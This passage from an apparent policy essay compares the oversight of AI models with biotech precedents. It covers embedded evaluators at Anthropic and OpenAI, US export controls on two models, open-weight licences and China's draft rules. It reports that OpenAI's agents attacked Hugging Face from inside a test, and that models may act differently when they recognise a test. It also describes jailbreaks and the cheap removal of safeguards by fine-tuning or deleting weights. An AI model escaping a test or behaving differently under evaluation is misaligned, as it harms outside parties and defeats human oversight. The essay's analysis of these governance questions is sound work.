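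The companies said they had to protect their technology and make sure growers followed the EPA's rules. Those are fair reasons to control who plants the seed, but they do not justify letting a company decide which questions a university entomologist asks about a product already growing on millions of acres.

Later that year the American seed industry adopted principles for research on seed already on sale, and companies signed general agreements with universities. Scientists covered by these agreements could study yields, pests and environmental effects, and publish the results, without asking permission for each experiment. They still could not use the seed for breeding or reverse engineering, and the agreements did not cover seed that was not yet on the market.

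In 2011 entomologists at Iowa State University reported that rootworms in some Iowa fields had become resistant to one of the insecticidal corns. Their study may have been possible without the new agreements, but it shows why regulators need evidence from people who do not sell the seed.

### Who may test a closed model?

Anyone with an account can question a closed model after its release, much as university scientists can now test seed that is on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing after release comes too late. A model may do damage inside the company before then, and much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had an interest in this conclusion because it was seeking such work,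 but it had a good example. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Apollo says the problem arose too early in development for a test of the finished model to catch it.

In October, Anthropic gave six staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk team. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so outsiders would see the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic does not pay METR for this, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

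Anthropic also gave up its veto over publication. It had a veto over an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but removed nothing from it. The new terms, quoted by the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, let the company require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

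METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much those redactions can matter. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, which sounds broader than the categories it had announced. The company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe much of the missing material in general terms, but readers could check only part of its reasoning.

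OpenAI's arrangement, announced in November, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four AI research organisations as assessors: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.

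*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics found this far short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before talking substantively with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the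 assessors.

| | Seed scientists after 2009 | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can test | Scientists at any university with an agreement | Six staff | Six staff, for four months |
| What they can examine | Seed already on sale | Internal tools and systems, about as the company's own risk team can | Selected models, training records and approved employees |
| Company's say over publication | Little, within the agreed kinds of research | No veto, but it can require redactions | It can request redactions of confidential information |

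The AI evaluators can see much more than the seed scientists could, including products that are not yet on sale. But there are very few evaluators, the company chose them, and nobody else can repeat their work. If a corn study looks wrong, another university can repeat it with another bag of seed. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access.

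Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In September, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objected that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. The published terms resolve neither objection. A bank cannot dismiss its examiner after a bad report, because the examiner's powers come from law. Until a law gives evaluators similar powers, their access depends on the owner's consent, as the seed scientists' access did in 2009.

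### Nineteen days without two models

The US government has already controlled models without owning them. In early June 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to companies it had vetted, and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, to everyone else. On June 12 the government imposed export controls on both, and Anthropic shut off access. Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, reports that a jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its safeguards) prompted the controls, and that Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had alerted the government. Access returned on July 1.

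Biotechnology regulators could not completely remove an engineered crop once it had spread through the food supply. In 2000, campaigners found StarLink, an engineered corn that the EPA had approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. Farmers had planted it on less than 1 per cent of American corn land. Food companies recalled hundreds of products, but tests continued to find traces of StarLink for years. Its owner, Aventis, had patents and contracts with growers but could not use them to get the corn back out of the grain supply.

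Anthropic's tight private control of its models made public control so effective. It could withdraw them at once when ordered to because customers had never received the weights. If it had released the weights for download, the same order could have stopped new downloads from Anthropic but not the use of existing copies.

The order was also indiscriminate. Anthropic had first offered Mythos models to organisations that could use them to find and repair security flaws, and those with the new version lost their access too. An order to withdraw a product also does nothing about a model the company is still testing, and the Hugging Face attack began with a model in testing.

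### Is secrecy a stronger safeguard than a patent?

Keeping weights secret gives a developer more control over a particular model than a patent gives its owner over a particular organism. The developer can refuse a customer, watch for misuse, add a safeguard overnight or switch the model off, whereas a patent owner has to discover the misuse and go to court. The developer can also enforce a ban on dangerous uses itself. An open-weight licence can include a similar ban, but the developer can't enforce it by cutting off access because users already have the file.

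That control depends on security. A gene remains patented even if someone steals it, but anyone with suitable hardware can run stolen weights, and a thief will not keep the safeguards. It also depends on whether the developer can control the model itself. Unlike Chakrabarty's bacterium, which could not try to find a way out of its flask, OpenAI's agents attacked another company from inside a test.

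The developer also has to be willing to use its control when that costs money. The Broad Institute gave up uses that probably mattered little to its income. An AI company that delays its best model may lose customers to a rival within weeks. Outside evaluators can make the company's choice more visible, and a regulator can make the choice for it.

Secrecy is weakest against independent development. In the anticommons that Heller and Eisenberg feared, any one owner could block a useful project. With dangerous capabilities the danger is reversed, because any one owner can release what the others hold back. Suppose five developers can each build a model that helps to design a pathogen, and each will keep it under control with probability 0.9. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five do so is:

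0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, or about 59 per cent.

Perfect security at one developer would raise that figure only to about 66 per cent. A safety law could bind all five developers. A patent on the method they all needed could also bind them, but only within one country and for 20 years, and its owner would first have to publish how the method works.

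## What can an open-release licence enforce?

An open-release licence is hard to enforce against anyone who hasn't accepted it. If weights have no copyright, the licence is at most a contract, which doesn't bind a stranger who later receives the file. It also can't bring back copies that people have already downloaded. Biologists had similar trouble when they tried to share genome data, plant research tools and seeds with conditions attached. The schemes that lasted mostly relied on a funder or supplier that scientists would need again, or on terms simple enough to accept without a lawyer.

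### The licences of late 2026

Companies now release some very large models openly. The French company Mistral put its trillion-weight Large 4 on Hugging Face in late October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), and Amazon published Ergo, a programming model with 1.1 trillion weights, on December 1. Anyone can download such models, but the licence terms vary widely.

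Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow any use if people keep certain notices. Apache 2.0 also licenses the contributors' patents on the work, but users lose that patent licence if they file a lawsuit claiming that the work infringes a patent.

Meta's April 2025 licence for Llama 4 includes a policy against uses such as fraud and weapons development. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model needs separate permission. The main purpose of Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) is to ban certain uses. The first public versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion came with one in 2022. That licence bans uses such as harassment and medical advice, and anyone who passes the model on has to impose the same bans on the recipient.

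Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo. According to Cornelißen's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), people may modify and sell the model if they include the licence with every copy. But a company that hosts Ergo for outside customers needs a separate contract if its corporate group's revenue from all sources exceeds $20 million in twelve months. A retailer with $1 billion in sales would therefore need a contract to earn $5,000 from hosting, while a start-up that earned $19 million entirely from hosting would not. Amazon sells access to Ergo through its own cloud service, so the rule protects it from its largest potential competitors.

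Ergo's licence also forbids deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards or using the model to reconstruct its training data. It doesn't specify which country's law applies or whether people may train other models on Ergo's outputs.

Mistral had released its previous large model under Apache 2.0. Three weeks before the new weights came out, Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral was expected to use a custom licence this time.

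### What stands behind the terms

Open-source software licences rely on copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), Robert Jacobsen had released free software for controlling model trains, on condition that users credit the source. A company copied the code without doing so. The Federal Circuit held that breaking such a condition can be copyright infringement, not just a breach of contract, so Jacobsen could seek an order to stop the copying. A copyright owner can seek the same order against someone who never agreed to the licence.

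Henderson and Lemley argue that the threat to withdraw copyright permission probably fails for weights, because nobody needed that permission. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* calls contract drafting "the last real line of defence" for weights. Contracts suit a company selling access to known customers much better than one giving a file to the public.

Suppose Dana downloads a model and accepts its licence. She gives a copy to Eli, who posts it on a website where Farah finds it. The developer can sue Dana if she broke her promises, but Farah has made none. Even if Eli kept the licence text with the file, Farah could argue that she didn't need the developer's permission and received nothing from it in return for a promise. American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something for it.

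| | MIT and Apache 2.0 | Company licences such as Llama's and Ergo's | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gives the terms force if weights have no copyright | Almost nothing, apart from Apache's patent clause | A contract with each person who accepted the terms | The same, plus each distributor's contract with the next person |
| Is Farah bound? | Probably not, though the terms ask little of her | Only if she accepted them herself | Only if Eli made her accept them, and then Eli may be the only one who can sue |
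| Can the developer take the model back? | No, and Apache's licence is expressly irrevocable | Meta can end the licence of someone who breaks it, but cannot delete the file | Stable Diffusion's licence reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but the file contains no means of doing so |

Apache's patent clause is the exception because a patent binds Farah too. If the developer had patented a method the model uses when it runs, Farah would need permission to use it and would have a reason to keep to the licence's terms.

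The RAIL rule fails if one person in the chain ignores it, and many people do. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt et al., 2025) traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 per cent of the cases where a project used a model, the restrictive terms disappeared because the project carried a permissive licence. The figure doesn't measure deliberate evasion, because some developers may have meant that licence to cover only their own code, but the next user would still see no restriction.

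Courts may be more willing to enforce bans on harmful uses than bans on competition. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a group using a model for a disinformation campaign. The developer could argue that it objects to the purpose of the copying rather than the copying itself, so federal copyright law shouldn't override its contract claim. They think judges might accept this argument on policy grounds. The argument would help against Dana but still not against Farah.

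A statute can fill part of the gap. California's AI Transparency Act requires large developers to include hidden markers in generated images, video and audio, and to make licensees keep that feature. A developer that learns that a licensee has removed the feature must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. This duty to stop comes from the statute, so it applies regardless of who owns the weights, but the state can enforce it only against licensees it can find.

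### Enforcement so far

No developer had sued over a model's terms by 2025, although Henderson and Lemley saw an obvious test case in Stable Diffusion, which people had openly modified to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The model's licence forbids this. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that offered to make such images. He relied on California's law against unlawful business practices, so he did not need to show that anyone had accepted a licence.

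Developers have had more success with requests to websites. After Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, the company sent a copyright notice to GitHub, which removed a program for downloading the weights. A website that complies with such a notice gets legal protection, so it has little reason to ask whether copyright covers the weights. But the person who posted the file can object, and the developer must then either sue to defend a copyright that may not exist or let the website restore the file.

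Deleting the official copy of an openly released model does not remove the copies other people have made. In April 2024 a Microsoft team released WizardLM-2 under Apache 2.0 and withdrew it within about a day, saying the team had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. Others had already copied and reposted the weights, as the licence allowed. Later that year the company Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and users kept downloading the model from copies hosted elsewhere.

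Ergo's ban on bypassing safeguards failed just as quickly. By December 2, one day after the release, Cornelißen had found versions on Hugging Face with the safeguards removed. Amazon could ask the site to take them down, but it could not ask the people who had saved copies to delete them.

Commercial terms are therefore the most likely to work. A large hosting company has a legal department and a reputation to protect, and may need the developer's help with the next model, so it will probably sign a contract even if a court might not have required one. Someone planning a cyberattack has none of these reasons to comply with a use restriction.

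### Genome data: a rule for suppliers and a rule for users

The leaders of the Human Genome Project agreed at a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996 that laboratories had to publicly post every assembled stretch of DNA longer than about 1,000 letters, preferably within a day. The rule placed no conditions on people who used the data. It bound only the laboratories that produced the data, and their funders could stop paying them if they disobeyed.

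That made it enforceable, because there were few laboratories, each wanted further grants, and anyone could see whether new sequences had appeared online. The principle has lasted, though funders have since relaxed the timetable. In 2003 they extended early release to other projects that produce data for the whole field, while asking users to let the producers publish the first full analysis. The NIH's 2014 policy lets scientists hold back human data for up to six months.

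The International HapMap Project tried to bind users instead. It began in 2002 and mapped common genetic differences in 270 people from Nigeria, China, Japan and the United States. Its organisers feared that a company might combine the early data with its own and patent the resulting patterns, preventing others from using them. Anyone who wanted the detailed data therefore had to click to accept a licence, promising not to restrict other people's access through patents and to share the data only with people who had made the same promise.

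The second promise was meant to solve Farah's case, but it kept the data out of the main public databases, whose users had not accepted the licence. The HapMap project dropped the licence in December 2004. By then it had released enough data for scientists to work out the patterns easily, and a company can't patent what is already public or obvious. The organisers found that publishing the data in full protected it better than the licence had.

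Publication would do less for a developer that wants to prevent misuse. It can stop a rival from patenting the same method, but it can't stop anyone from using the model to write malicious code.

### Plant tools, plasmids and seeds

The BiOS licence relied on patents, a stronger legal right, and still struggled. Cambia, a non-profit in Australia, launched it in 2005 for its patented tools for moving genes into plants. Many companies held patents on the use of *Agrobacterium*, the usual carrier, and one of Cambia's tools used other bacteria instead. Licensees could use the tools without paying royalties and could patent the crops they made. In return, they had to share improvements to the tools with other licensees.

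Cambia's patents bound everyone, so its terms had more force than those of a model licence. But a right to exclude people does little to spread conditions if they don't want the thing being licensed. The new carriers were generally less efficient than *Agrobacterium*, and companies had to promise away improvements they had not yet made. BiOS never became an industry standard, and Cambia put more of its effort into a free database of patents.

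The arrangement for plasmids has lasted much longer. In 1995 the NIH published a standard material transfer agreement, the UBMTA, so that universities would not have to negotiate each exchange. Hundreds of institutions have signed it. Under the agreement, the recipient may use the material for teaching and non-commercial research but may not pass it on without consent. The supplier keeps ownership of the original material and its unmodified copies, while the recipient owns new modifications, except for any original material they contain.

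Standard agreements still left some paperwork, and Addgene, a non-profit founded in 2004 near Boston, removed much of it. Scientists deposit a plasmid once, and Addgene checks it, stores it, collects recipients' agreements online and mails out the samples. It has shipped more than a million samples.

A plasmid is nearly as easy to copy as a file, since bacteria will copy it overnight, and a scientist could quietly give one to a colleague. Many scientists still order plasmids from Addgene because they get a checked sample with a reliable record of what it contains. Their universities also have a reason to keep to the terms that come with the plasmids, because they want to order again. Hugging Face could give model licences some of the same support by keeping the original terms attached to each derivative model. It couldn't prevent copying elsewhere, but most honest users would see the right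 licence.

Some biologists thought the standard agreement, the UBMTA, was too restrictive. The OpenMTA, introduced in 2018 by a group that included the BioBricks Foundation, lets recipients sell the material and pass it on. Providers who use it give up most control over the material, so they have few terms left to enforce. It remains much less common than the UBMTA.

The Open Source Seed Initiative gave up on an enforceable licence. Its founders, plant breeders and academics in the United States, first drafted a legal agreement, but it was several pages long, too long to fit on a seed packet, and would have had to accompany every later generation of seed. In 2014 they used a short pledge instead. People may do anything with the seed except restrict what others do with it or its descendants, and they must pass on the pledge.

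The initiative accepts that a court might not enforce its pledge. Breeders have still pledged more than 500 varieties, mostly vegetables sold by small seed companies that share the initiative's aims. The pledge has lasted partly because few of those companies would want to patent the seed. No large company that could profit from breaking the pledge has tested it.

Legal strength thus had little to do with which schemes survived. BiOS faded despite its patents, while the seed pledge has lasted for more than a decade with almost no legal force. Bermuda and Addgene did best because scientists depended on the people who set the terms. Users stop depending on an open-weight developer once they have the whole model, unless they also want its next one.

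### The case for release

People who have a model's weights can study and change it without asking its developer. The gains in research after DuPont eased its terms for engineered mice suggest how much this can matter. Soligo and colleagues provided a more direct example in 2025, when they studied why training a model on narrow bad advice, such as harmful medical tips, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba and found a pattern in its internal calculations that accompanied the bad behaviour. Removing that pattern also reduced the behaviour in versions trained on other kinds of bad advice. An outsider can't run this experiment through a website that returns only text, because it requires access to the model's internal calculations.

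Open weights also let outsiders check a model without the developer's consent. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of DeepSeek's models, which it had run on its own computers. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most resistant model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the test. DeepSeek could not withhold this unfavourable result. METR's staff at Anthropic can see far more, but only with Anthropic's permission.

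Release also gives customers an alternative to the leading closed models. In a software engineering test reported by Amazon (2026), the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 per cent and Ergo 74.2, while Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On a set of scientific tasks in the same report, Kimi scored 35.7 per cent and Ergo 21.3, well below GPT-6 Astra's 67.9. But a business that mainly needs code can now choose among several suppliers, and any company hosting an open model can compete on price if the licence permits.

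A customer with its own copy also keeps the model if the developer closes down or withdraws it, as Anthropic had to do with two models in June 2026. Mistral makes this argument for Large 4, presenting it as a model that European institutions can own and control. But running a copy is expensive, because Ergo's smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four of Nvidia's newest data-centre chips, or eight of the previous type, according to Cornelißen. Most people who are allowed to download it will have to pay someone else to run it.

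### The case against release

A developer that releases weights gives up every safeguard that depends on its own computers, such as closing an abuser's account. The safeguards trained into the model remain, but they are easy to remove. Henderson and Lemley cite an experiment in which researchers stripped ChatGPT's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than a dollar, and another in which deleting about 3 per cent of an open model's weights removed its safeguards.

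The safety figures that accompany a release describe the model as published. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. But someone who wants help with an attack can fine-tune the refusals away and keep the model's skill at finding security flaws, which the company advertises for defence.

As a precaution, Mistral offered the model through its own service for three weeks before releasing the weights. Developers, security specialists and government authorities could test it while Mistral could still switch it off. But Mistral kept training the model during those weeks, and the version it released scored 41 per cent on one programming test, up from 28 per cent. Unless the testers also examined that version, their findings apply to a weaker model than the one anyone can now download.

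Supporters of release reply that what matters is the danger a new model adds to that of models already available. This is a good argument about Large 4, which scored 51 per cent on the cyber index that Mistral cites, while two other open-weight models scored 56 and 57. Withholding it would have denied attackers very little. OpenAI applied the same test in 2025 to its open-weight model, gpt-oss. Before release, its researchers fine-tuned the model for biological and cyber misuse to see what a well-equipped attacker could achieve. They found that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk and added little to what existing open models could do.

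The weakness of this argument is that small steps add up. If each of ten releases is only 10 per cent more dangerous than the last, the tenth is far more dangerous than the model that preceded the series:

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times.

Every developer in that series could truthfully have said that its own release made little difference. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would avoid the problem, but developers would have to agree on it, or a government would have to set it, before someone crossed it.

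Researchers have made some progress on safeguards that survive release. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from the training data, so that their models, with 6.9 billion weights, never learned it. The models resisted up to 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens of the missing material, but they could still use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt. The method is also harder to apply to cyberattacks, because attacking a program takes much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing one.

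### What the biological record leaves out

On research, the biological record supports the case for open release, but on licences it supports the case against. It is a poor guide to misuse, because biologists chose mostly harmless things to share this way, such as cancer-prone mice and open-source carrots. Governments control smallpox by allowing only two laboratories in the world to hold the virus, rather than by relying on material transfer agreements. The United States also requires registration and background checks for work with many other dangerous pathogens.

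Scientists have openly published some dangerous information, including the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus in 2005. But someone who downloads that sequence still needs a laboratory, materials and considerable skill to make the virus, while someone who downloads a model's weights needs only computers, which anyone can rent, and can use the model the same day. Decades of open genome data without a catastrophe are therefore weak evidence about the risk from open weights.

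Genome research has one good example of a failed recall. In 2008, Homer and colleagues showed that someone with a person's DNA profile could tell whether that person had taken part in a study, using only published group averages. The NIH quickly moved such data behind access controls, but it could not retrieve copies already downloaded. Nobody had foreseen the method when the data came out. An open-weight model carries the same risk, since people may find new ways to draw out dangerous abilities long after its developer has finished testing.

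### China's draft exemption

China's draft export controls of October 16, 2026, would cover 23 AI technologies, including ones involving large models and agents. In its explanation of the draft, China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), proposes to exempt technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Banning the export of weights that people around the world already have would achieve nothing.

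New releases would still need a licence if they contained restricted technology, but the ministry promises to grant it automatically, in most cases as soon as the company files. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that putting a restricted model on foreign servers would also count as an export, but serving foreign customers through a website or programming interface would not. The government would thus learn of an open release before it happened, when it could still be stopped.

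Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies, naming the recipient and the intended use. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open releases by October 22. These early registrations suggest that Beijing intends to supervise open release rather than end it, though it could still become stricter. The draft would completely ban exports of AI technology that generates and alters malicious code by itself, and the ministry doesn't specify in its explanation how capable a general-purpose model must be to fall under that ban.

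For some cell and gene therapies, the same draft would prohibit Chinese companies from transferring ownership of certain technologies abroad but let them license those technologies to foreign partners. A company that licenses a patented therapy keeps the patent and can end the deal if the partner breaks it. The draft would give an automatic licence to companies that publish weights, even though they can't end a deal this way.
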